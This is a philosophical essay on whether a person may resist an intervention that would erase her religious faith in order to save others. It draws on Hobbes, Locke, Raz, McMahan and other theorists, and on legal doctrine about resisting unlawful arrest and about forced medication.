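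The views differ most over the loss of Nora's faith. McMahan assumes that the limit for jamming the bomb doors is higher than 20 civilians for each villager. If losing a faith is half as bad as dying, and the limit falls in proportion, the 20 patients count against Nora's jammer as much as 40 civilians would against one villager's. McMahan doesn't say whether 40 would be too many. For Steinhoff, the answer depends on whether losing a faith is more like losing a limb or losing some insulin. A limb seems closer, since the faith supports so much of what Nora does, but someone who has never had a faith may find this hard to judge.

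If freedom of thought is absolute, the technician may not be justified on this setting. *Enslaving Minds* reports that a UN special rapporteur has suggested that changing someone's thoughts by altering their brain chemistry is usually impermissible. It adds that the law can't coherently give absolute protection against a wrong that is sometimes justified. So anyone who thinks that saving twenty lives, or twenty thousand, could justify erasing Nora's faith has to give up the claim that her protection is absolute.

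On the highest setting, Nora stands to lose nearly as much as a villager, so the verdicts on killing apply most easily here. McMahan would probably let her use the jammer, because the ratio is again about 20 to one. Steinhoff would probably allow the gun too.

The setting matters less to whether Nora may use the mirror than to whether she may use the jammer or the gun, because the mirror always does the technician as much harm as it spares her. If it spares her a bad week, it gives him one, which is proportionate. Whether she may use it depends on whether she may redirect a harm towards someone who still has a right not to suffer it, and McMahan is equally uncertain about this on every setting.

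The highest setting also harms other people. Nora's father would lose a daughter who loves him, and her friends would lose her friendship, although she would still know all their names. Unlike McMahan's villagers, Nora is not a recluse. Her commitments are largely to people, so if the signal replaces nearly all of those commitments, the technician also has to justify the harm to her father.

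## Does legitimate authority remove the permission to resist?

If Nora has a liberty to resist, a legitimate court order might remove it. Suppose the implants will fail in a week instead of within minutes, which leaves time for a hearing. This time the signal works only if every implant of this type is in range, so the technician needs Nora to attend, though the loss of her faith still does nothing to help the patients. A statute lets judges order treatments that save lives. After hearing from the hospital and Nora's lawyer, a judge orders the technician to send the signal at noon on Friday and orders Nora to attend and not obstruct him. If she stays at home, bailiffs will fetch her. The judge is honest, the procedure is fair, and the state is about as legitimate as any existing state.

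Authority could matter here in three ways. It could give the bailiffs permission to use force on Nora, include a power to impose duties on her, or give the state a claim that people not resist its officers, whatever else they owe it. The first doesn't imply the others, because a person can be permitted to use force on someone who has no duty to submit, as when boxers may hit each other but may also dodge.

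### Hobbes and the condemned man

Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher best known for defending absolute government, thought that a sovereign could have the right to punish someone who kept the right to resist. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people without a government, each free to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. To escape the war that results, they agree with one another to give up most of this freedom and obey a sovereign. But in the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that people give up rights only for some good to themselves, so nobody can give up the right to resist an attempt on their life. He says the same of wounds, chains and imprisonment, because victims gain nothing by putting up with them, and because a man who sees others coming at him by force can't tell whether they mean to kill him. A subject can therefore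 agree that the sovereign may kill him if he breaks the law, but he can't agree not to resist.

The right to punish must then come from something other than the criminal's consent. In *Of Punishments, and Rewards*, a later chapter, Hobbes explains that subjects never granted this right. They laid down their own natural liberty to use force, and the sovereign kept his. They also promised to help him punish others, but not themselves. Hobbes concludes in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* that even a justly condemned man may disobey an order to kill or wound himself, or an order not to resist those who assault him.

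*The Right to Punish* (2024), a set of course notes from Pomona College, separates four elements of the position of Hobbes's sovereign. Only he is capable of punishing, he has a liberty to use force, nobody else has that liberty, and his subjects agree to help him. None of these gives the condemned man a duty to submit. The sovereign has a permission to coerce and a very wide power to impose duties, but he has no claim that the people he is about to hurt not resist.

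Hobbes thinks everyone already accepts that criminals do no wrong by resisting punishment, because states send them to prison under armed guard. But the guards show only that people expect criminals to resist. People can expect resistance and still think it wrong, just as banks hire guards because they expect robbers.

Hobbes doesn't extend this liberty to resisting the sovereign on behalf of another person, guilty or innocent, because such resistance would leave the sovereign unable to protect anyone. So Nora's father would have to leave the mirror alone. Hobbes makes an exception for a group who all expect death for rebellion or some other capital crime. They may defend one another, but those who are offered a pardon lose the plea of self-defence. By analogy, if the judge had ordered ten visitors to attend, they would be allowed to resist together, but a visitor whom the judge then exempted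 would have to stop helping the rest.

### A blameless liberty

Ristroph (2009), in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory*, asks how a state can have legitimate authority to punish someone who has a right to resist. On her reading, the right is only what Hobbes called a "blameless liberty". It resembles Hohfeld's privilege because it doesn't oblige the state to stop. She doesn't think the two are identical, since a Hohfeldian privilege implies that other people lack a contrary claim and Hobbes's rights don't. The difference hardly matters to Nora, because neither would oblige the bailiffs to leave her alone.

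According to Ristroph, breaking the law returns a criminal and the sovereign to a state of nature with each other. But Gutnick Allen argues in *Thomas Hobbes's Theory of Crime and Punishment* (2016) that Hobbes's criminals remain citizens with legal rights, and that he distinguishes them from rebels and enemies, who are outside the state. Nora's case suggests that the liberty to resist doesn't depend on Ristroph's explanation, because Nora has broken no law and Hobbes gives the innocent the same liberty as the guilty.

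Other readers think the liberty undermines Hobbes's theory. Mansell, in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, argues that recent reinterpretations can't answer the charge that Hobbes contradicts himself. The two permissions to fight are consistent with each other, as with the boxers, but the condemned man's permission is hard to reconcile with a sovereign whose commands are supposed to be absolute.

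Ristroph doesn't expect any society to tolerate people like Clyde Barrow, of Bonnie and Clyde, who killed several officers and vowed that nobody would take him alive. She suggests that societies already tolerate milder resistance through the rights of the accused. Scholars have struggled to explain how a right to silence helps innocent defendants, but it is easier to explain as a small, enforceable version of Hobbes's liberty to resist punishment, which the guilty also have. She explains the right to present a defence in the same way. These rights are weaker than Hobbes's liberty because they don't permit violence, but stronger because courts enforce them.

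This helps answer a question the blood donation case left open, whether Nora may stay silent if a court asks which of her beliefs stands in the way. Hobbes held that a man need not confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon. Similarly, American courts can compel testimony if the witness has a guarantee that prosecutors won't use it against them. But Nora isn't afraid of prosecution, so immunity from it is useless to her. Her equivalent of a pardon would be a promise not to use her answer to erase the belief, and a court that made this promise would have no reason to ask. If silence is a tolerated form of resistance, her claim to it is at least as good as an ordinary defendant's.

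Lies have had less legal protection. Some American courts used to excuse people whose only false statement to a federal officer was a simple denial of guilt, a doctrine known as the "exculpatory no". The Supreme Court rejected it in 1998.

Ristroph thinks that a state respects the people it punishes by acknowledging that punishment is against their interests and isn't legitimate from their perspective. Suppose the judge sentences Victor, who sabotaged the implants, to lose his deepest commitments. An ordinary prisoner can spend twenty years thinking that his sentence was wrong, but Victor may stop thinking so once the technician carries out his. The state would then have removed the perspective that Ristroph wants it to acknowledge, which is all the more reason to let him object beforehand.

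### Does a right to stay alive protect a faith?

Hobbes defines the right of nature as a liberty to preserve one's "own Nature", which he explains as one's own life. Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, argues that self-preservation justifies disobedience only in strictly limited circumstances, and that Hobbes doesn't let subjects judge for themselves the matters on which the sovereign legislates. On this narrow reading, Nora has no liberty to jam the transmitter, because its signal threatens neither her life nor her limbs.

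Martinich, in a review of *Hobbes on Resistance*, explains why wounds and imprisonment are nevertheless on Hobbes's list. In the seventeenth century wounds often became infected, and prison was a common step on the way to execution, as it was for Walter Raleigh and Charles I. A painless signal that leaves Nora healthy is not likely to lead to death. But bailiffs who drag her from her house and tie her to a chair use the kind of force Hobbes had in mind. The narrow reading therefore has the odd result that Nora has a duty to walk to the hospital but, if she fails to go, may fight the people who come to take her there.

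Susanne Sreedhar, whose book Martinich is reviewing, thinks that Hobbes's subjects keep a wider set of rights, including some that apply when their lives are not directly threatened. One principle she finds in Hobbes is that people transfer only the rights they must to achieve the purpose of their agreement. Hobbes describes that purpose as the security of a person's life, and of the means of preserving it so "as not to be weary of it". This seems promising for Nora, but she may not be weary of her life after the signal, since she will have new things to care about. The phrase better describes the effect of the transmitter's lowest setting, which leaves her listless for a week, than that of the setting that removes her faith.

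Another passage in Hobbes may help Nora more. He says that whether subjects may refuse a dangerous or dishonourable order depends on whether refusing would frustrate the purpose of having a sovereign. For example, everyone able to bear arms must fight if the defence of the commonwealth needs them all at once. Twenty deaths in a hospital are terrible but don't bring down a state, so if Nora regards attending as a betrayal of God, she could argue that the order is dishonourable for her and that she may stay at home. This argument stretches Hobbes, who was thinking of tasks subjects perform rather than changes they undergo.

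Hobbes probably never considered an order like this one, because he didn't think a ruler could carry it out. He says the law can't take away natural qualities such as courage and wisdom, so their loss is not a punishment. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, he says neither rewards nor torture can give people faith or take it away. Hobbes doesn't list values among the things people may defend, but this is weak evidence that they must surrender them, because he thought what the technician can do was impossible.

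### Socrates stays in prison

Socrates is the standard example of someone who could have resisted a sentence and chose not to. After an Athenian jury sentenced him to death, his friend Crito offered to help him escape, but he refused and later drank the hemlock. In Plato's *Crito*, he says he has in effect agreed to abide by the city's judgements by living there all his life, and that a city can't survive if private individuals set its verdicts aside. He concludes that a citizen must persuade the city or obey it. If he is right, Nora may argue until Friday but must then attend.

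But in Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that he would refuse an acquittal if the condition were that he give up philosophy. He submitted to death, which left his commitments intact, but he wouldn't have obeyed an order to abandon them. A treatment like Nora's might have produced a contented old man who had stopped asking questions. He might still have submitted to it, since he thought it better to suffer a wrong than to do one. But his example doesn't show that he would have, because he remained faithful to his values by accepting the verdict.

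### Orders that replace a person's own judgement

Socrates appeals to an agreement that Nora may never have made. Joseph Raz offers a different basis for a duty to obey, which Jonathan Parry's *Authority and Harm* explains and extends. According to Raz, one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by judging each case alone. The directive then replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

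The replacement matters because it reduces mistakes. Suppose judges get one case in ten wrong, while people whose own values are at stake get three in ten wrong. Someone who treats an order as just one more consideration will follow their own judgement whenever they think other considerations outweigh the order, and so will make some mistakes they could have avoided. They do best to put their own assessment aside, even though they will then obey some mistaken orders. The exception is a mistake, large or small, that is so clear that nobody has to repeat the judge's reasoning to see it, such as an order to send the signal to patients who recovered last month.

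Nora can reply that the judge can't help her comply with a duty she doesn't have, and by assumption she has no duty in the Signal case to give up her commitments for the patients. But people are bad at judging how much they themselves must sacrifice for others. If the judge is more likely than Nora to be right about whether she has this duty, Raz's account gives her a reason to defer to the judge about that too.

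Nora's better reply is that authority has limits. In some parts of life, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Parry gives the examples of leisure activities, romantic partners and religious affiliation, and says that commands on such matters are void. Although the judge hasn't told Nora what to believe, the signal will settle her religious affiliation more thoroughly than a command to convert, which she could obey outwardly without changing her beliefs.

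Parry thinks that in distributing serious harm, getting the right result matters more than deciding for oneself. Nora's order concerns both harm and religion, so this distinction doesn't settle her case. One of his refinements may help. An authority can be better placed than its subject to judge some relevant reasons but not others. Its order then replaces only the reasons it judges better, and the subject may weigh the order against the rest. On this view, Nora should defer to the judge about how many patients are dying and whether there is another treatment. But she may be better placed to judge what her faith means to her life, and if so, she may weigh that against the order. Her faith might outweigh the order, but only if it is important enough to justify letting twenty people die.

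### Whom does the order bind?

Parry mainly discusses people who harm others because an authority tells them to. He imagines citizens who dig trenches to divert lava from crowded areas to emptier ones. He argues that if they save more lives by following their government's instructions than by digging wherever each thinks best, they must sometimes follow even a mistaken instruction that kills innocent people and isn't the lesser evil. In such cases, the instruction justifies a killing that would otherwise be unjustified.

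Even if a legitimate authority's order justifies an act, it doesn't follow that the victims must put up with it. In another of Parry's cases, a legitimate authority mistakenly orders soldiers to annex a neighbouring state's territory. Even if the order justifies the soldiers in invading, he thinks it is clear that the inhabitants may fight back, because the order gives reasons only to the people it addresses. McMahan's reason for denying that the bombers are liable doesn't apply to these soldiers either, since the order justifies them in acting *against* a just distribution of harm.

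An order can nevertheless remove the permission to resist if it also binds the victim. Parry uses this to explain why an innocent suspect may have to submit to a mistaken arrest. To show that this duty doesn't depend on the aggressor's justification, he imagines a state that orders its citizens not to fight an unjust invasion. If the order binds them, they must not resist, even though the invaders have no justification.

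So if the judge had ordered only the technician to act, the order would not have given Nora a duty to let him. The twenty lives would still count against her using the jammer. The order to Nora herself could give her that duty, but only if the court has authority over her. Suppose the hospital is near a border and the signal reaches Nora at home on the other side. The court's order might still bind the technician, but Nora would owe the court no more obedience than McMahan's villagers owe the bombers' government.

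### Leaving the officers alone

William Edmundson, in *Three Anarchical Fallacies* (1998), separates the claim to non-resistance from the power to impose duties. He argues that a state can be legitimate even if its citizens have no general duty to obey its laws. Legitimacy requires only that they have a duty, which other considerations can sometimes override, not to interfere with the administration of the law. On this view, Nora may have no duty to volunteer under the statute, but once the judge has made an order about her and the bailiffs are carrying it out, she must not jam the transmitter or fight them. It is less clear whether merely staying at home counts as interference.

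Edmundson's position almost reverses that of Hobbes, who gives subjects a sweeping duty to obey the law but lets them fight officers who come to hurt them. Edmundson doubts that there is a general duty to obey, but he tells people not to fight the officers. His view seems better suited to ordinary cases. Someone who ignores a pointless regulation on an empty street does little harm, but courts could settle very few disputes if every loser could barricade the door. The argument is weaker when the loser can't recover what the court takes. The owner of a wrongly seized car can appeal and get it back, but if bailiffs take Nora to the hospital, her appeal may succeed after she has stopped wanting to win it. A legitimate court could reduce this problem by suspending the order until her appeals were over, provided the patients could wait.

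Thorburn (2008) argues in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* that the criminal law treats a normally forbidden act as justified only if someone with the relevant power decided beforehand that it was. Courts then review only whether that person used the power reasonably. A prison officer who punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence is a vigilante, even if the court later chooses the same punishment. By the same reasoning, a technician who sent Nora's signal on Thursday, before the judge had ruled, would have no legal justification, however many lives he saved.

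Thorburn's decision-makers include parents, ships' captains and, in emergencies, ordinary citizens, including those who use force to defend themselves. He regards such citizens as temporary public officials. Nora might claim to be one in the original Signal case, where she has no court to consult, but she can hardly claim this once a judge has heard her and ruled against her. Thorburn's account concerns legal justification, however. He cites Mitchell Berman's point that the criminal law doesn't treat even morally permissible civil disobedience as justified. So Thorburn's account explains why a court would convict Nora of jamming the transmitter, but not why jamming it would be wrong. He adds that a decision should stand only if whoever made it had jurisdiction, and it isn't obvious that any court has jurisdiction over Nora's faith.

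### Is belief any business of the court's?

John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that governments have no authority over belief. People set up governments to protect their lives, liberty, health and property, and they can't hand over the care of their souls, because nobody can believe something just because a ruler says so. A government's only tool is force, and force can't produce the inward conviction that true religion requires. Even if it could, people's salvation would depend on where they were born, because rulers disagree about religion.

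The clergyman Jonas Proast replied in 1690 that force can work indirectly. A fine can't make a man believe, but it can make him consider arguments he would otherwise ignore. Jeremy Waldron similarly objects that governments can shape beliefs by controlling which books people read. The technician's signal makes the difficulty worse because it can remove a belief directly. If the only objection to governing belief is that it can't work, the objection fails once somebody invents a method that works.

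Locke could fall back on the claim about what religion requires. A faith that a machine installs might be worthless to God, however sincerely the person holds it. That is an objection to a court that wants to give people the right faith, but Nora's court only takes one away and has no interest in her salvation. (Locke refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought their oaths were worthless, so he might have worried about what she would become.)

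Locke's limit on government also depends on what a law is for. He says a ruler may not ban the sacrifice of calves in worship if people may lawfully kill calves at home. But if disease has destroyed much of the country's cattle, the ruler may forbid all slaughter for a while, even though this also stops the sacrifices. Friday's order resembles the cattle law, since its purpose is to save lives and it would be the same if Nora's implant held her love of chess. An order in the blood donation case is different, because there the court sets out to remove her faith. Locke's argument counts heavily against that order and much less against Friday's. A defender of Nora could answer that the cattle law only delays worship and leaves the worshippers' beliefs intact, while the signal ends Nora's faith.

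When a law within the government's authority requires something that a person's conscience forbids, Locke advises them to refuse and accept the punishment. A law that exceeds that authority, for instance by forcing people to join another church, doesn't bind them. Locke's advice to refuse works if the state needs the person's cooperation. Nora could stay at home and go to jail for contempt of court with her faith intact, but the advice is no use to her if the bailiffs can carry her to the hospital.

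### What Nora may still do on Friday

Under each of these accounts, Nora may argue her case, and none gives her a reason not to. They differ on what else she may do. The table applies them to Friday's order, which none of these philosophers discussed.

| Account | Staying at home | Jamming the transmitter | Fighting the bailiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes, read narrowly | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
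| Hobbes, read broadly | Probably permitted | Perhaps permitted | Permitted |
| Socrates in the *Crito* | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Raz | Only if the order is void or her faith outweighs it | The same, but harder to justify | The same, but harder still |
| Edmundson | Unclear | Not permitted, unless something overrides the duty | Not permitted, unless something overrides the duty |
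| Locke | Permitted if she accepts the penalty | Not permitted, unless the order exceeds the court's authority | Not permitted, unless the order exceeds the court's authority |

Hobbes's permission to fight the bailiffs is the hardest of these verdicts to accept. The bailiffs have a right not to be harmed, and a liberty that rests only on Nora's own survival doesn't explain why she may break their arms. This isn't a problem for Hobbes, because his natural rights put no duties on anyone. But if people have claim-rights against harm, Hobbes can show at most that Nora has no duty *to the state* to hold still. She would still need a justification for hurting the bailiffs, who are less directly involved in erasing her faith than the technician is.

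A legitimate order therefore removes a permission to resist only by giving the person a duty to obey, and it can do that only within the limits of the court's authority. That authority is most doubtful when the court aims to change the person's values, and less doubtful when it aims to save lives and the person loses the values as a side effect. If Friday's order binds Nora, she may not jam the transmitter, even if she was permitted to jam it the week before. If the order is void, she must still justify jamming it to the twenty patients, whose claim to be rescued never depended on the court's authority.

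## What if the person cannot tell whether the interference is justified?

In the standard cases, the people involved know all the relevant nonmoral facts. McMahan stipulates this for the bombers and the villagers, and it is also true of Nora and the technician in the Signal case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the debate about defensive harm concerns what people may do given the actual facts, though a growing literature addresses what they may do when they are uncertain.

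Suppose instead that Nora is alone in a corridor when a technician speaks over the intercom. He says he is about to send a signal that will erase her faith and save twenty patients on another floor. She can't see the patients. He may be right about them, he may have misread their charts, or he may have made them up because he dislikes her religion. She has a jammer that can block the signal, and about a minute to decide whether to use it.

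### Justified by the facts or by the evidence

The signal is justified relative to the facts if the facts give the technician a good enough reason to send it, whether or not anybody knows this. It is justified relative to his evidence if he would have a good enough reason if things were as his evidence suggests. In the case of the careful driver whose car goes out of control, driving was permissible relative to the driver's evidence, because he had no reason to expect the car to fail, but impermissible relative to the facts, because he was about to endanger a pedestrian.

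The same distinction applies to resistance. If the patients exist but everything Nora can see and hear suggests a hoax, her evidence may justify jamming the transmitter even if the facts don't. The technician has the charts, so his evidence is different. Nora and the technician can therefore each be justified, relative to their own evidence, in trying to defeat the other, as even Moore and Hurd accept.

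| | The signal would save twenty patients | There are no patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nora submits | She loses her faith and twenty people live | She loses her faith for nothing |
| Nora jams the transmitter | She keeps her faith and twenty people die | She keeps her faith and nobody is harmed |

If Nora submits to a hoax, she loses the commitments she has built her life around, and nobody gains anything. If she jams a genuine rescue, twenty people die. Both losses are permanent, but the second is much larger and falls on other people. If she uses the gun, the technician dies too, and he may have honestly misread a chart.

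How much Nora needs to find out depends on which view of justified threateners is correct. McMahan thinks the villagers may jam the bomb doors even though the raid is justified. On that view, if twenty lives are not too many, Nora may use her jammer without knowing whether the patients exist. On Frowe's view, whether she may use it depends on whether they exist.

A simple way to allow for doubt is to multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability that they are at stake. If Nora thinks there is a one in ten chance that the twenty patients exist, jamming the transmitter would cause two deaths on average, and she can ask whether she would be permitted to jam it if she knew that two people would die. Likewise, if the technician's evidence supports only a one in ten chance that the patients are in danger, he would be erasing her faith to save two lives on average, which may be too few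 to justify it. But it isn't obvious that a small risk of twenty deaths should count the same as two certain deaths.

Nora may also be unsure about the moral question. McMahan's villagers know all the nonmoral facts but could still wonder whether 100 lives are enough to oblige them to let the raid succeed. McMahan himself changed his mind about whether they may shoot down the plane. It would be odd to expect Nora to settle such a question in a minute.

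### Two unreliable judges

People tend to overrate whatever they stand to lose. Someone who wonders whether she is overrating her car can judge by the other things she cares about. Nora has a further difficulty, because her faith is one of the things she would use to judge how much her faith matters. If it teaches that keeping the faith matters more than any number of lives, she will conclude that she may let the patients die. Similarly, a man whose cult taught him to distrust outsiders will distrust the outsider who tells him that the cult deceived him.

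She can check whether she is favouring her own commitment by imagining a visitor who is just as deeply committed to something she dislikes, such as a militantly atheist society. Would that visitor be entitled to jam the transmitter? If she would tell the visitor to stand still, she should stand still too. This test does not detect a mistaken belief that she applies to everyone.

Her judgement still counts for something. The argument for dismissing it would discredit anyone's defence of any deep value, so a tyrant could use it against every dissident. It also gives no reason to trust her judgement after the signal, which would rest on whatever values the signal had left her. And her faith doesn't make her any worse at noticing factual errors, such as the technician naming a ward that closed last year.

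The technician has biases too, since the patients are his responsibility and Nora is a stranger. Grieving families will blame him if he wrongly holds back, but if he wrongly goes ahead, the one person with a grievance may no longer feel it, so he could make the same mistake for years without hearing a complaint. Raz's argument for letting someone else's judgement replace one's own works only if the other person is more likely to be right, and Nora's bias doesn't show that the technician is.

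### The homeowner's mistake

Suppose Nora reasonably decides that the announcement is a hoax and shoots the technician, but the patients are real. The nearest parallel is the encyclopedia's case Mistake, in which a homeowner aims a shotgun at an escaped murderer's innocent twin. The twin has done nothing to lose his right not to be harmed, but the homeowner isn't to blame because she can't tell him from a real attacker.

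Philosophers disagree about whether the homeowner is liable to defensive harm. On the culpability account, which Ferzan defends, only people who are open to moral criticism are liable, so she keeps her rights. On the responsibility account, which McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, she is liable because she is morally responsible for threatening someone who has a right against it, so the twin or a passer-by may shoot her first. If this account also applies to Nora, a guard may shoot her to save the technician, although she has done nothing blameworthy.

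Defenders of the responsibility account often compare the homeowner to a gambler. She acted on evidence that might have been misleading, so if someone has to suffer for that, it is fairer for her to suffer than the twin. Critics reply that gambles are usually optional, whereas the homeowner seems to have a duty to stop the man at the door if her evidence is that he has come to murder her child. They think it is unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what she had reason to believe she must. This reply helps Nora less than it would help a parent who defended her, because Nora is free to give up her own commitments.

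Nora's mistake also differs from the homeowner's because the twin threatens nobody, while the technician really is about to erase Nora's faith. She is wrong only about whether he has a good reason. If Steinhoff is right that justified attackers are liable, the technician may have had no right against being shot, even though the patients were real. In that case, shooting him wrongs the patients but not him. If McMahan is right that justification defeats liability, shooting him wrongs him as well.

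The technician may share responsibility for the mistake. McMahan argues that if two people are responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and the harm involved in preventing it can't be divided between them, the more responsible one should suffer all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. Suppose the technician could have removed Nora's doubt in a few seconds by switching on a video link to the ward, but didn't bother. It is then harder to say that she alone was responsible for the risk she took.

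### Resisting an unlawful arrest

Courts have long dealt with people who believe, rightly or wrongly, that an officer has no authority to seize them. In *Resisting Unlawful Arrest in Mississippi*, Hemmens traces the common-law right to resist an unlawful arrest to an English case, *The Queen v. Tooley*. A London constable arrested a woman for being disorderly, although he had no warrant and hadn't seen her do anything wrong. Three armed men came to free her, and one killed a man helping the constable. The court held that the illegal arrest was enough provocation to reduce the crime from murder to manslaughter. Later courts extended the rule to the person under arrest and fully excused resisters who had only assaulted the officer.

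People who used this right took the risk of being wrong. If a court later found the arrest lawful, they couldn't claim provocation, however sincerely they had believed it was unlawful. The officer took a similar risk, unless he had a warrant that looked valid. People had to submit to such a warrant even if it later turned out to have a technical defect.

American courts adopted the rule. In 1900 the Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction of John Bad Elk, a policeman on the Pine Ridge reservation. He had fired his gun into the air, and three other policemen came to his home without a warrant to bring him in for questioning. He shot one of them dead. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the policemen were entitled to arrest him.

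Scholars began to attack the right to resist an illegal arrest in the 1920s. In 1942 Sam Bass Warner, a Harvard law professor, argued that resistance had become more dangerous because officers now carried pistols, and that an innocent man wouldn't kill to avoid a few days in jail. Hemmens objects that people also died in the old cases. He adds that courts have given little attention to the original reason for the right, which was that an illegal arrest is an affront to a person's dignity and sense of justice.

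The critics' view prevailed in the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws published in 1962. Under Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, people may not use force to resist an arrest by someone they know to be a peace officer, even if the arrest is unlawful. A New Jersey court was the first to abolish the right, in 1965, according to an article quoted in JURIST's *A Knee on All Americans* (2020). By the time of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Moreira* (1983), courts in eleven states and legislatures in nineteen had barred people from resisting an unlawful arrest unless the officer used excessive force. Hemmens later counted a dozen states that still allowed resistance. Snopes also reports that only a minority of states recognise the right, and only in a limited form.

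The change came mainly because people can now submit to an arrest and contest it later. Hemmens mentions civil suits, habeas corpus (by which a court can order a prisoner's release) and better conditions in jail. The Massachusetts court called self-help "anachronistic" now that people under arrest have these protections.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Shonna Hobson* (1998) concerned a mother who wouldn't let police take her five-year-old son to the station to ask him about a stolen bicycle. When they tried to arrest her without good grounds, she struck an officer. The court accepted that Wisconsin had always allowed people to resist such an arrest, and upheld the dismissal of the battery charge. But it abolished the right for future cases. The trial judge had favoured keeping an exception for threats to health or safety that were "not susceptible of cure later in a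 court room". If that exception also covered values, it would fit Nora's case closely.

Doubt is almost irrelevant under the modern rule on resisting arrest. People must not fight the officer even if they are certain that the arrest is unlawful, and even if they are right. That is reasonable when a mistake means a night in a cell and a court can repair most of the damage.

### Forced medication

Forced medication is closer to Nora's case because it acts on the mind. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington v. Harper* (1990) concerned Walter Harper, who was in prison for robbery. He took antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for years, then refused them in November 1982. Staff at a prison for mentally ill offenders medicated him against his will for about a year, and did so again after he spent a month elsewhere.

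Under the prison's policy, staff could do this if a prisoner had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm to himself, other people or property. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official held a hearing first, and none of them could be treating him at the time. The prisoner had at least 24 hours' notice, during which staff could not medicate him. He could attend the hearing, call witnesses and question the staff, with help from a lay adviser but not a lawyer. He could appeal the decision to the superintendent and ask a court to review it.

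The Supreme Court upheld the policy. It accepted that Harper had a significant interest in avoiding the drugs, but held that a state may force them on a seriously mentally ill prisoner if he endangers himself or others and the drugs are medically good for him. No judge has to approve the treatment first. Justice Kennedy wrote that a disturbed patient's intentions are hard to assess and "will be changeable in any event".

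Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, thought the reviewers were biased. They and the treating doctors were colleagues who reviewed each other's decisions, and they also had to keep order in the prison. One doctor wrote that a higher dose would sedate Harper at night and spare others from supervising him so closely. Stevens also thought the safeguards were weak. Harper's first adviser asked three questions at the hearing, and the next five never spoke. Some of the drugs last for weeks, so even after a day without a new dose, a prisoner might have to argue against a drug while still under its influence.

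Justice Kennedy cited studies in which independent reviewers agreed with the decision to medicate in 95 per cent of cases in an Oregon hospital and 100 per cent in Ohio. Internal reviewers agreed less often, in 75 per cent of cases in Ohio and 67 per cent in a Minnesota hospital. Justice Stevens replied that in New Jersey, review by an independent psychiatrist had stopped or reduced 59 per cent of dosages, compared with 2.5 per cent after the state switched to internal review. Frequent agreement could mean that the doctors were usually right or that the reviewers deferred to them, so the figures don't show who should decide, though they do suggest that having an outside reviewer guarantees little by itself.

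The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a defendant whom the Court assumed was not dangerous. Charles Sell, a dentist with a long history of delusions, faced charges of fraud and attempted murder. A magistrate found him unfit to stand trial, and he refused the drugs that might have made him fit. The Court held that the government may medicate a defendant solely to make him fit for trial, but only if a court finds that:

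- important governmental interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime;
- the drugs are substantially likely to make him fit, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that interfere significantly with his defence;
- less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve substantially the same results; and
- the drugs are medically appropriate for him.

Before allowing force, a court must also consider milder means, such as ordering the defendant to take the drugs and punishing him for contempt if he refuses. The Supreme Court set aside the order against Sell, partly because the experts had focused on whether he was dangerous and had not asked how the drugs might affect his trial.

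Defendants normally cannot appeal until their trial is over. Sell could appeal earlier because the order conclusively settled an important question that was separate from his guilt, and a later appeal would have come too late. By the time of the trial he would already have been forcibly medicated, "the very harm that he seeks to avoid", and an acquittal couldn't undo that. The magistrate had suspended the order so that Sell could appeal before anyone medicated him.

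Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it was enough that an appeal court could later overturn the conviction. But that would remedy an unfair trial, not an unwanted change to someone's mind. *Sell v. United States* (2004), a comment in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, objects on more practical grounds that the ruling gave other defendants an incentive to obstruct justice with inappropriate early appeals. Delay can also hurt the defendant. Sell's lawyer told The New York Times that his client had already spent longer in custody than he would if convicted. Even so, guidance from the Cuyahoga County Court of Common Pleas in Ohio repeats the conditions from Sell's case and treats forced-medication orders as immediately appealable.

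### When nobody is left to object

Antipsychotic drugs treat an illness, and Nora is well, so applying these cases to her extends them. But the reasoning about timing readily applies to her. It is fair to tell people to submit now and object later only if a later objection can still put things right and they will still be able and willing to make it.

An unlawful arrest usually meets both conditions. The transmitter's lowest setting, which makes Nora listless for a week, roughly meets them too. She can sue when she recovers, but she might be too listless to meet a short deadline, such as the 24 hours prisoners had to appeal to the superintendent in Harper's prison.

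Permanently erasing Nora's faith fails the first condition, for the same reason that a later appeal would have been too late for Sell. It may also fail the second, because the signal removes the commitments that gave her a reason to protest. Harper was still protesting at a hearing more than a year after the forced medication began, but Nora may not want to. Her father could complain for her, but a judge would probably ask what Nora wants, and she might say she would rather go sailing.

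This also makes mistakes harder to discover. A court that waits for complaints will hear from people who kept enough of their old values to object, but it may never hear from those whose values were changed most thoroughly. Officials could then take the silence as evidence that their decisions were good, even though they should equally expect silence if the decisions were bad.

So the usual reason for submitting to a doubtful arrest doesn't apply to a permanent change of values. That doesn't permit Nora to resist, because the patients, if they exist, still have a claim to be rescued. The Supreme Court addressed Sell's difficulty by allowing him to appeal earlier, not by permitting him to fight the doctors.

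### Review, a stay and an advocate

A hearing before the change would let Nora object while she still cares about what she stands to lose. It could also catch the misread chart or the imaginary patients. Stevens's criticisms suggest that the hearing should be conducted by someone who neither works with the technician nor benefits from the result. That person still couldn't tell Nora with certainty how much her faith is worth, but Nora would no longer have to rely on the technician's word about the patients.

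A stay suspends an order during an appeal, so that a court does not discover its mistake only after the signal has made it permanent. But if the patients will die within minutes, a stay has the same effect as the jammer, and a judge who granted one would need as good a reason as Nora does.

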